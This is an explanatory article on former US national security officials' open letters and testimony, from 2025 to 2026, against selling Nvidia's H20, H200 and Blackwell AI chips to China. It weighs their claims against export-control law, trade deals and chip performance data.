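# Former US national security officials' open letters against AI chip sales to China

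## How AI chips became part of US trade talks with China

Since July 2025, former US national security officials have signed a series of open letters opposing the sale of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China. Twenty officials and policy experts signed the first, which was sent to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 28 July 2025. The signers included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, Nextgov reported in *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*. They objected to sales of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers. The Trump administration had blocked H20 sales in April 2025 on security grounds. In July it agreed to let them resume, and Lutnick said publicly that this was part of a deal for Chinese magnets. In later letters, former officials asked Congress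 to step in over more powerful Nvidia chips.

### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple calculations at the same time. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images but which also suit the arithmetic of AI models. Developers link thousands of these chips in data centres, so how fast they pass data to one another (interconnect bandwidth) matters as well as how fast each one runs.

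AI chips are used both to train models and to run them, which is called inference. Training builds a model by processing a huge body of text or other data and adjusting the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Training depends mostly on raw calculating speed, while inference depends more on memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its memory. This is because the chip has to read the weights again for each fragment of an answer, which often takes longer than the calculations.

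When US officials drew up their first limits on AI chips, inference seemed less important than training. In its paper *The H20 Problem*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wanted H20 sales stopped, argued that this had changed. "Reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 improve their answers by doing more inference before they reply. Developers also use inference while building a model, to generate synthetic training data and for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts and learns from the ones that score well. A chip that is slow at training can therefore still help to make a better model.

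### How an export licence works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the detailed rules. The rules also cover many goods made abroad with American content, which matters because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan.

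For most chips, BIS uses performance limits to decide whether a seller needs a licence to export to China. Since October 2023 it has looked mainly at total processing performance, roughly the amount of arithmetic a chip can do in a second, and performance density, which is that figure relative to the chip's size. Sellers can generally ship chips below the limits without a licence. To ship chips above them, sellers must apply for a licence, which BIS can grant, refuse or make conditional.

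Much then depends on the review policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), a note by Congress's research staff, distinguishes two policies that recur throughout the dispute. Under a "presumption of denial", the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejects an application unless the applicant can show good reason to approve it, which some trade lawyers regard as effectively a ban. Under case-by-case review, the outcome is open and BIS can set terms. The terms in its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), for example, include testing of the chips by an independent laboratory in the United States and proof that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers.

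A chip below the limits may still need a licence because of its buyer or intended use. The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence, and a separate rule covers chips bound for a supercomputer in China. The 2018 act also bars the government from charging any fee "in connection with" a licence application, a provision that had little relevance until August 2025.

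### From the 2022 limits to the H20

In October 2022, BIS imposed its first broad controls on AI chips for China, which covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia responded with two versions for the Chinese market, the A800 and H800. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia got them under the limit by slowing the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

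BIS closed that gap in October 2023 by adding measures of total performance and density. The next month Nvidia announced three more chips for China, the most important of which was the H20. It is an H100 with fewer processing cores, which keeps its calculating speed under the 2023 limits, but it has high memory bandwidth, which those limits did not count. The Institute for Progress estimated that the H20 was about 20% faster at inference than the H100, which Washington had banned. The institute was arguing for a ban, but the neutral Congressional Research Service also describes the H20 as optimised for inference and memory bandwidth.

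### The April 2025 ban

Nvidia could sell the H20 to most Chinese customers without a licence until 9 April 2025. That day, the US government told the company that it now needed a licence to export to China the H20 or any chip matching its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. On 14 April the government added that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), filed with the US securities regulator on 15 April, gives both dates. Nellis and Freifeld reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* that the requirement also covered the MI308, a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD.

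The filing shows that the ban came in April, and Nvidia (2025) repeated the 9 April date in its quarterly results. Some reports, including The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick for reversal on China, semiconductors*, put it in May. They may have confused the ban with different chip measures that BIS announced on 13 May, when it scrapped the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme.

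The ban was formally a licence requirement, but the government issued no licences until August. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the same quarter.

The stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The Institute for Progress had made a detailed version of that case just before Nvidia's disclosure. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. The institute estimated that a site with more than about 2,700 of them would count as a supercomputer, so the buyers would have needed some 500 separate data centres to stay within the rule. They were unlikely to spread the chips so widely, because AI companies gain a lot from putting their chips in one place. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, later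 used a higher threshold of roughly 4,550 chips in a letter (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). Even that threshold would mean nearly 290 sites. All of this is reasoning about likely use, though. The institute conceded that the buyers might in theory comply, and the government's notice, as Nvidia summarised it, also concerned a risk and not a proven violation.

### Rare earths and the July reversal

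Nvidia received the notice during a tariff war. US tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 145% and Chinese tariffs on US goods to 125%, and Beijing suspended exports of seven heavy rare earths and the magnets made from them, according to NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025).

Rare earths are 17 metals used in phones, electric vehicles and weapons. China dominates the market and does almost all the refining of the seven suspended metals. American manufacturers therefore had hardly any other sources, and Beijing could put pressure on both civilian industry and defence suppliers just by withholding export permits.

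Negotiators met in Geneva in May and in London in June. Between the two rounds, US officials accused Beijing of withholding minerals it had agreed to release, Fortune (2025) reported. In late June, Lutnick announced a signed deal. He told Bloomberg that once China delivered rare earths, "we'll take down our countermeasures" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). One of these was a licence requirement that Washington had imposed on chip-design software in May. BIS dropped it in July, after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American companies.

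Until then, officials had denied that AI chips were part of the bargaining. On 12 June Lutnick said that giving China the most advanced chips was "never on the table", according to Bloomberg Law's *China Having Advanced Chips ‘Never on The Table,’ Lutnick Says* (2025). His statement does not rule out bargaining over the H20 if that chip is not counted among the most advanced. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, made a broader denial in testimony the same day. When a congressman asked whether he had approved any export controls to strengthen the administration's position in trade talks, Kessler said he had not, and that controls rested on an assessment of national security and foreign policy interests.

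On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, had met Trump a few days before. Lutnick explained the decision on 15 July. "We put that in the trade deal with the magnets," he told Reuters, in a report carried by Malay Mail (2025). He told CNBC that the US had "held it up" and then, "in the magnets deal with the Chinese", had "told them that we would start to resell them".

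In the same CNBC interview, Lutnick played down the chip itself. He said the United States did not sell China its best product, "not our second best stuff, not even our third best", and added, "I think fourth best is where we've come out." *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) also reports the commercial aim, which was to sell China enough that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them.

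Lutnick returned to the subject on 23 July. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lutnick* (2025), he confirmed that Washington had offered to lift the H20 controls in exchange for looser Chinese restrictions on magnets. He also said that the H20 was now comparable to the best chip from Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, and that Trump had decided China could buy it "if things are going well with China". That condition concerns relations between the two governments, not what the chip can do.

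Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was as direct as Lutnick, calling the H20 controls "a negotiating chip that we used" in Geneva and London. Raja Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on two House committees, compared that remark with Kessler's testimony in a letter of 27 July, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025) published. They wrote that either the administration had believed in April that the chip was dangerous and was now giving up security, or it had restricted a major American company merely to gain leverage.

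A third possibility is that officials sincerely changed their minds about the chip between April and July. Lutnick's and Bessent's claims about Huawei suggest this, but those claims gave too little weight to how many chips Huawei could make. Kessler had estimated in June that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, while Chinese companies had 1.3 million H20s on order. Moolenaar also objected to the "fourth best" ranking because it compared the H20 with chips that China could not buy. He wrote that the H20 should be compared with chips that Chinese companies could get at home in useful numbers, and he judged it far superior to those.

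By July, two cabinet members were describing the April controls as a bargaining chip. The public record does not show whether anyone intended them as one from the start, and the remark "We held it up" is consistent with either possibility.

### The 15% arrangement

In August 2025 BIS approved sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 to China on the condition that the companies give the government 15% of the revenue. Neither the law nor past practice gave reason to expect such terms. If H20 sales had continued at the pace of the last quarter before the ban fully affected them, Nvidia would have paid about $690 million a quarter. Trump said he had told the company to "pay us as a country something because I'm giving you a release".

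Fifteen House Democrats replied in September with a letter (Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez, 2025) arguing that the arrangement violated both the 2018 act's ban on licence fees and the constitutional clause that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Congressional Research Service cited the same two provisions but was more cautious, because the facts were still emerging and the constitutional clause does not cover genuine user fees. The Democrats also argued that if a chip poses an unacceptable security risk, no percentage of the sales makes the risk acceptable.

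Under this arrangement, the American sellers offered cash for the release of the chips, whereas in the magnets deal China had offered minerals. The Congressional Research Service noted that some former US officials objected to both and said earlier administrations had refused Beijing's attempts to negotiate over security controls. Soon after the approval, Beijing raised security concerns about the H20 and urged Chinese companies to avoid it. It also pressed Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Chinese chipmakers struggle to produce.

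The main decisions after August 2025 were these:

- **30 October 2025:** Trump meets Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea; in that autumn's trade talks, the Institute for Progress notes, he withholds the B30A, a proposed chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation.
- **8 December 2025:** Trump announces that approved Chinese customers may buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20.
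- **13 January 2026:** The Bureau of Industry and Security issues a rule putting H200 applications under case-by-case review.
- **19 November 2026:** A rule on remote access to chips through foreign data centres takes effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

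## The July 2025 letter against H20 sales

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, published the letter to Lutnick two weeks after Nvidia announced that H20 sales would resume. The signers called the reversal a "strategic misstep" and asked him to keep the April ban. Their factual claims about the chip's speed, the Chinese military and the supply of chips to American companies are not equally well supported.

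### Who signed

Nine of the twenty, including Pottinger, the former deputy national security adviser, signed as former officials or government staff. David Feith had been a deputy assistant secretary of state and had worked at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy. Liza Tobin had been the council's China director under Trump and Joe Biden, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision*. Stewart Baker had been an assistant secretary of homeland security and general counsel of the National Security Agency, the US electronic spying service. The other five had worked at the Pentagon, in the White House budget office or for Congress.

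Mark Montgomery, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, signed as a retired rear admiral. The remaining ten gave only private affiliations, mostly with think tanks such as the Hudson Institute and American Compass. They also included Julius Krein of the magazine *American Affairs* and Kyle Bass of the investment firm Hayman Capital.

The count of nine leaves out at least one former official. Brad Carson, listed first, signed only for ARI, where he is president. MacKenzie notes in ARI's press release, *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, that Carson had also been under secretary of the Army and acting under secretary of defense.

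### How the H20 compares with the H100

The signers wrote that the H20 "outperforms even the H100" at inference. Tim Fist, one of the signers, had co-written their source, the Institute for Progress paper with the 20% figure. That paper took the figure from *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), an article by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, so the letter adds no independent support for it. SemiAnalysis published the article on 9 November 2023, when Nvidia had samples of the H20 but had not started mass production.

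The figure does make sense for one part of inference. A language model handles a request in two stages. It first reads the prompt, processing many tokens (words or parts of words) at once. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and memory bandwidth limits its speed at this stage. The chip does only one or two operations for each byte of weights it fetches, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), so faster calculation hardly helps.

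Suppose a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, so that it fits on either chip. To generate one token for one user, the chip must read 70 gigabytes of weights from memory and do about 140 billion operations. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) lists a memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second for the H20 and 3.35 for the H100. At those rates, reading the weights takes the H20 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 20.9. The arithmetic takes either chip less than half a millisecond. The H20 can therefore generate at most about 57 tokens a second and the H100 about 48. The 19% difference is very close to the SemiAnalysis figure.

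Reading the prompt is limited by calculating speed instead, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for every token in the prompt. The H20 calculates at only about 15% of the H100's speed, so the same model would need about 1.9 seconds to read a 4,000-token prompt on an H20, compared with 0.28 seconds on an H100. The first three rows below are published specifications, and the other three are calculated from them for the 70-billion-weight model.

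| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Computing speed (8-bit operations) | 296 trillion/s | 1,979 trillion/s |
| Time to write one token for one user | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms |
| Time to read a 4,000-token prompt | 1.9 s | 0.28 s |
| Users served at once before calculation becomes the limit | about 37 | about 295 |

These times are best cases. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (Chen, 2026) found that the H100 reached only 27% of its peak bandwidth when running models of 7 to 8 billion weights for a single user. Chen did not test the H20, so the real single-user gap between the two chips could be wider or narrower than 19%.

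The last row of the table matters more for a commercial service, which answers many users at once. The chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to every user's next token, so each extra user adds arithmetic but little fetching. In the example, the H20 reaches the limit of its calculating speed at about 37 users, while the H100 reaches its limit at nearly 300, if it has enough memory for all their conversations.

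How soon the H20 reaches this limit depends on the model and on how engineers spread it across chips. Liu analyzed a model like DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses only a fraction of its weights for any one token, running on 16 H20s. In one common arrangement, the chips ran out of memory at about 70 simultaneous requests, well before calculation became the bottleneck. In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) found that on a single H20-3e, a variant with faster memory, calculating speed limited the step in which DeepSeek's models refer back to earlier text. They redesigned that step to suit the chip and got 22% to 35% more output from a group of eight. A Chinese company can work around some of the H20's weakness by changing the model.

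Measurements from large services do not support the signers' broad wording. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s. With prompts of about 4,000 tokens, each eight-chip server processed 16,500 input tokens a second and generated 5,700 output tokens a second. For a DeepSeek model of the same design on H100s, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports 50,300 and 17,400, respectively. The H100 servers were about three times as fast at both stages, including output generation, where the H20 is supposed to have the advantage.

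Differences between the two tests make that ratio an imperfect comparison of the chips. The H100 team spread the writing stage over 72 chips, while Ant used 16, and a bigger cluster can serve more users per chip. The H100 team also simulated one speed-up technique instead of running it, and Ant had to meet limits on response time. Even so, Zhang and colleagues reported that calculating speed limited the H20's performance when it served large batches of users, as its specifications would suggest.

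The H20 can outperform the H100 at generating answers for a few users at a time, but not at "inference tasks" in general. The signers did not need that broader claim to make their main point, that the H20 was not an outdated chip. Moolenaar's comparison with Chinese-made chips supports that point better. The Institute for Progress put Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, at about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Ant's engineers called the H20 "widely available" and built a very large service on it.

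The signers also predicted that Chinese developers would rely on the H20 to build their next generation of frontier models. A year later, engineers were still adapting new Chinese models to the chip. LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) describes running that model on H20s, with special software to handle a 4-bit number format that the chip does not support directly. The paper covers only running a finished model, so it does not show that developers used H20s to build one. It also does not show that the H20s were available because of the July decision, since Nvidia had sold about a million of them in 2024, when it needed no licence for most customers.

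### Whether sales to China cost American buyers chips

The signers argued that every H20 for China used scarce resources that could have gone into chips for American developers. They wrote that the H20 shares many components with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and passes through many of the same factories and packaging plants. They cited the $16 billion of Chinese orders.

Independent evidence supports the idea that the products compete for capacity. In 2023 Patel and colleagues noted that the H20 needs CoWoS, the process the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses to join a processor to its memory. They had expected CoWoS capacity to catch up with demand by late in the second quarter, but dropped that forecast when they learned of the new China chips. The April 2025 ban freed capacity. Nvidia cancelled H20 orders and gave up its reserved production slots, and TSMC moved the lines to other work,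 according to the reports collected in TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s H20 Production Faces Challenges* (2025).

The signers' evidence of a shortage in July 2025 was weaker. They wrote that Blackwell chips were "reportedly sold out until Q4 of 2025", but they cited an article from 11 October 2024, more than nine months before the letter, which reported that the next 12 months' supply was sold out. They also cited research projecting that US data centre growth would take 90% of the world's chip supply through 2030. The signers called that scenario unlikely, so the figure may reflect inflated projections as much as a real shortage.

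A bigger problem for the claim is that Nvidia had already made many of the chips. It had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock, according to unnamed sources in Business Day's *Nvidia orders 300,000 H20 chips for China, boosting TSMC production* (2025), or about half of the 1.3 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. Selling finished chips takes no factory time from anyone, so "every H20 chip" was wrong for these chips. An American company could in principle have bought them instead, but the signers' complaint was about production.

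The claim applies better to new chips. The Standard's *Nvidia orders 300000 H20 chips from TSMC due to robust China demand* reports that Nvidia ordered 300,000 more H20s after telling customers it had no immediate plans to restart production. Huang had said that restarting the supply chain would take nine months. If TSMC's lines were full, making those chips would have displaced other production, though not necessarily Blackwell chips for American customers.

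In September 2025 Nvidia stated that "selling H20 has no impact on our ability to supply other NVIDIA products", and that it had enough H100s and H200s to fill every order without delay (TipRanks carried the text). A few days earlier Huang had told investors that "everything is sold out", including those two chips. Tom's Hardware found the two statements impossible to reconcile. Nvidia said that cloud companies had rented out all the chips they had running, but that it could still supply more. This explanation is coherent, but Nvidia did not say that Blackwell chips were plentiful. It had also hardly begun to sell H20s to China again, so its experience could not yet show how selling a million more would affect supply.

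In a later paper on the proposed B30A chip, the Institute for Progress argued more carefully that sales to China would leave fewer chips for everyone else if, for example, world demand exceeded what factories could make. This may well have been true of Blackwell chips in 2025. Even so, sales to China would not have reduced the supply for other buyers one for one, and the argument did not apply to the chips already in Nvidia's warehouses.

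### Whether the chips would serve China's military

The signers wrote that they "fully expect" China's military, the People's Liberation Army, to use both the H20 and the AI models that depend on it. They cited military-civil fusion, China's policy of making civilian technology available to its military. They also cited a US official's statement, which Reuters had reported in June, that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to do so.

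Neither ground is specifically about the H20. The policy is good evidence that Beijing wants its armed forces to have civilian technology, but not of how often they get it or which chips they use. The official's statement is more specific, but it is an assertion about one company, and the signers added no evidence of their own. They then predicted without qualification that the chips "will enable autonomous weapons systems", surveillance and faster decisions on the battlefield.

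An Nvidia representative replied that the H20 "does not enhance anyone's military capabilities" and that the government has "full visibility and authority over every H20 transaction" (Combs, 2025, *Nvidia defends H20 GPU sales to China amid criticism from Democratic senators*). That visibility is limited, because a licence application shows the government who wants to buy a chip, but not what the buyer will later run on it or who will use the resulting model.

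More evidence came out after the letter. In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), drawing on an October 2025 report by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute that had examined Chinese military procurement records. According to Moolenaar, military hospitals and units that plan defence mobilisation had reportedly begun using DeepSeek models, and procurement documents and state media suggested the models were being tested in command and intelligence work. Police forces were reportedly building them into surveillance systems.

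This bears out the part of the prediction about models, at least for DeepSeek, but it does not show that the Chinese military used H20s. DeepSeek releases its model weights for free, so a military unit can run them on whatever chips it has. The Nvidia records that Moolenaar obtained concern help with training on the H800, not the H20. Using a model in a hospital or a planning office is also very different from using one in an autonomous weapon.

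The H20 therefore most plausibly helps China's armed forces indirectly, when Chinese companies use it to develop better models that the armed forces then adopt. Export licences can do little to prevent this. Moolenaar noted that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist when Nvidia's staff helped it, and that Nvidia treated it as an ordinary commercial customer. This supports the signers' warning that civilian and military customers in China are hard to tell apart, even for a seller acting in good faith.

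### The administration's reply and what became of the sales

The signers also argued that reversing the ban would weaken export controls generally by confusing allies and making the United States look less resolute. They thought it might encourage China to ask for more and lead some of the 24 other countries that needed licences for similar chips to do the same.

Five Democratic senators, including the minority leader, Chuck Schumer, sent Lutnick a similar letter on the same day. The Commerce Department did not respond when Export Compliance Daily asked about the two letters, but after the senators' letter it gave Combs a statement pointing out that the Biden administration had not restricted the H20 and that the chips had "flowed freely into China". The department promised to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each licence application and to consult experts across the government. Its account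 of the history was broadly right, but the department did not explain why the danger officials had seen in April was acceptable in July.

Other officials defended the sales on their merits. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had called the H20 a "heavily deprecated chip" and said the administration did not want to create demand for Huawei. Nextgov reported that Lutnick wanted the chips sold to China to stay "one step ahead" of what China could build itself. Huang had long argued that controls would encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market (Fortune, 2025).

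Oren Cass, the founder of American Compass and one of the signers, argued in ARI's press release that American businesses had made this mistake before. He said they had handed technology to China in the hope of a lasting place there, and that China had dropped them once it had its own alternatives. The dispute is over whether Chinese companies will put less effort into replacing Nvidia chips if they can buy them. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, whom Combs cites, concluded that strict US controls had pushed China to build up its own chipmaking. This finding supports Sacks's position, but it does not show that selling the H20 would have slowed that effort.

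The letter did not change the decision, and BIS granted licences in August under the 15% arrangement. But Beijing discouraged purchases amid rumours that the chip contained "backdoors", or hidden means of access. Later that month, Nvidia asked its packaging and memory suppliers to wind down work on the H20, according to a report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Nvidia replied only that it constantly manages its supply chain.

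In its results at the end of August, Nvidia disclosed that it had not shipped any H20s under the new licences, which covered only some of its Chinese customers (Capital Brief quotes the filing). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said Nvidia could sell $2 billion to $5 billion worth of H20s in the following quarter if geopolitical problems eased. The top of that range was less than a third of the $16 billion in orders that had alarmed the signers.

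## The warnings against Blackwell and H200 sales

While H20 sales stalled, Nvidia was developing the B30A, a stronger Blackwell chip for China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed American chip sales in Busan on 30 October 2025. That same week, many of the people who had opposed H20 sales wrote to the leaders of Congress, and Americans for Responsible Innovation announced their letter on 31 October. MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act* names Pottinger, Feith, Baker, Carson and Cass among the signers, all of whom had also signed the July letter. Chris McGuire, a former deputy senior director of the National Security Council, now joined them.

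In July the signers had asked a cabinet secretary to reverse one decision. This time they wanted Congress to write a condition on chip sales into law by passing the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act. The Senate had included the Act in the version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, that it passed on 9 October. The House version had no similar provision.

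### What the GAIN AI Act required

The Act would have put American buyers at the front of the queue. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) sets out the Senate version. A company seeking a licence to sell advanced AI chips to a "country of concern", a group of about two dozen that included China, had to certify three things:

- It had given American buyers public notice and the first chance to buy the chips.
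- It had no backlog of American requests for them.
- It could not "reasonably foresee" that the sale would cause such a backlog within 12 months.

BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to any company that could not certify this, according to Neuffer (2025), who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, the US chipmakers' trade body.

Carson and Cass had argued for the Act in a letter to the Senate on 9 September, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) published. They repeated the July letter's argument about shared production capacity and cited analysts who expected packaging to stay a bottleneck through 2028. Nvidia denied there was a shortage. Carson and Cass replied that, if so, the Act would cost the company nothing, because it could fill its American orders and then export.

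The certification was an odd test for people who thought the chips dangerous in Chinese hands, because it measured American supply. A seller could have passed it with a very powerful chip as long as no American buyer was waiting. They most likely supported it for tactical reasons. Huang had told investors in August that everything was sold out, so the certification would probably have blocked the B30A for as long as the shortage lasted. Senators could also vote for it without agreeing on how much the chip would help China's military.

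### The objections

Neuffer's letter has the best answer to Carson and Cass. He wrote that any single American buyer could delay an export indefinitely by expressing interest. Manufacturers make many of the chips to order, which takes months, so regulators might treat normal production time as a backlog. A company could then fail the test even when chips were plentiful. Brookings added that a forecast made in good faith can look careless a year later, when regulators know how the market moved.

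Neuffer also warned that the Act would extend controls to chips for gaming consoles and to more than 140 additional countries. Four days later, Carson and Cass wrote that it placed no restrictions on partners and allies. The text may have been narrowed after Neuffer wrote, because he was writing a month before the Senate vote and the two dozen countries in the Brookings account come from the version that passed. ITI (2025), a technology industry group, called the Act overly broad and expected the extra paperwork to strain BIS.

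Other critics denied that American companies were short of chips. In CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the trade lawyer Thomas Howell called the Act protectionism. He quoted Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, who had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years. Brookings argued that electricity was becoming the real limit, and quoted Microsoft's finance chief saying that the company had been short of space or power, not processors. If these critics were right, the Act would also have done less harm, because American companies that could not power more chips would have had little reason to claim them, and the exports could have gone ahead.

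The Brookings objection about prices applies whether or not chips are scarce. A Chinese buyer who knows that an American company can take over the deal at the last minute will probably offer less. Foreign chipmakers would also learn from the public notices which deals Nvidia was about to close. These problems would mostly have affected sales that the signers already opposed, but they gave any chipmaker that still hoped to sell to China good reason to fight the Act.

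The White House also opposed the GAIN AI Act. Sacks urged Senate Republicans in September to drop it, and the administration was concerned that it would conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China, according to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Congress left the Act out of the final NDAA. Jim Banks, its Republican sponsor in the Senate, had also introduced it as a separate bill in November, but it was still not law in late June 2026 (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026).

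### The H200 decision and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, on condition that the United States received 25%, and said that Xi had responded positively (MeriTalk). Trump did not approve Blackwell sales. The H200 belongs to the Hopper generation, like the H100, and Nvidia had not slowed it down for the Chinese market.

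The government collects its 25% as a tariff. Nvidia brings the chips from Taiwan into the United States, pays the tariff there, and then sends them to China. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Huang and Trump brokered this route. An import tariff is neither a licence fee nor a tax on exports, so at least in form it avoids House Democrats' two legal objections to the 15% arrangement for the H20.

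BIS issued its rule on 13 January 2026, moving chips in the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sellers had to meet terms on testing and customer screening, certify that American buyers had enough supply, and limit shipments to China to half the volume they sold in the United States. The supply condition resembles the GAIN AI Act, which the White House had opposed four months earlier. BIS can change its rule without Congress, which it could not have done with the Act.

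### Pottinger's testimony of January 2026

The day after the rule came out, Pottinger appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His written testimony, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* (Pottinger, 2026), lists what AI leadership needs: engineers, data, electricity, applications and powerful computers. He accepted that China was doing well on most of these, but said it lacked advanced chips and the ability to make them in quantity. He called this "the central bottleneck" keeping China from overtaking the United States. By this reasoning, selling H200s would ease that bottleneck.

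He then disputed three beliefs that he thought had misled the administration. The first was that Chinese chipmakers had nearly caught up. Huang had said in November that China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI". Pottinger pointed out that Beijing had just set aside nearly $70 billion in chip subsidies, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014, which he read as a sign of desperation. He also quoted speakers at a Beijing conference four days earlier. Lin Junyang of Alibaba gave China at most a 20% chance of having the world's leading AI company within five years. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, said production capacity was the main bottleneck.

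These witnesses are credible because they know their own companies' computing resources and had no reason to praise American policy. They may have had a reason to complain, though, since companies that want to import chips benefit if their government knows they are short of them. Pottinger's figures on chip quality come from McGuire, who had signed the autumn letter. McGuire calculated from Huawei's published plans that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap would reach 17 times by 2027.

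The second belief was that China would become "addicted" to American chips, as Lutnick had put it. Pottinger quoted Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who had told state media days before that China would keep pursuing independent innovation even if it imported Nvidia chips. Wei had said the purpose of importing technology was "to catch up better". Pottinger concluded that Beijing saw the chips as a stopgap until its own companies could push Nvidia out.

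The third was that America had already lost, which he dismissed as defeatism. He said Washington should let China spend hundreds of billions reinventing American technology, and should press the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their controls on chipmaking machines. He credited some Commerce officials with a "valiant effort" in writing conditions into the rule, but wanted Congress to reverse the policy permanently.

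Pottinger's testimony is weakest on the military. He said that H200s would improve China's nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones, biowarfare and several other capabilities, and he compared the sale to handing over the propulsion systems that keep American submarines quiet. But unlike a submarine propulsion system, which has one obvious use, a data-centre chip has thousands. His written statement gives no evidence on the disputed questions of how many H200s would end up doing military work and how much difference they would make there.

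Cass made a different argument at the same hearing. He told the committee that denying adversaries advanced compute was a matter of national security, then said he had copied the passage word for word from the Trump administration.

### Feith's figures

Five months later, on 11 June 2026, Feith quantified the Chinese shortage before the Senate Banking Committee. He said in *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026) that Huawei would probably produce only 1% to 2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. The estimate comes from the Institute for Progress, which measures capacity in equivalents of the B300, a recent Blackwell model. It puts US production at 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Huawei's at 62,000 to 160,000, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the US total.

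The institute campaigns against chip sales, and the comparison is between one Chinese company and the whole American industry. Including other Chinese chipmakers would raise the Chinese figure, but even if it doubled, China would still be making less than a twentieth of the American amount.

A country's total computing power also differs from its annual chip production, as Feith's second figure shows. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The range is wide because smuggling is secret. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the computing power in the country. Feith took the smuggling as proof that the controls hurt, since nobody would smuggle chips they could easily make at home, but it also proves that the controls leak badly.

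Chinese companies had apparently obtained Blackwell chips too, perhaps legally. From 2022, US controls covered Chinese companies at home and abroad. The Biden administration made those limits part of its AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration stopped enforcing in May 2025 without formally replacing it. Feith told the committee that a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could then buy servers full of Blackwells. BIS did not state that such sales needed a licence until 31 May 2026. So while former officials were campaigning in the autumn of 2025 to keep the B30A out of China, Chinese companies may already have had a way to get better chips in nearby countries.

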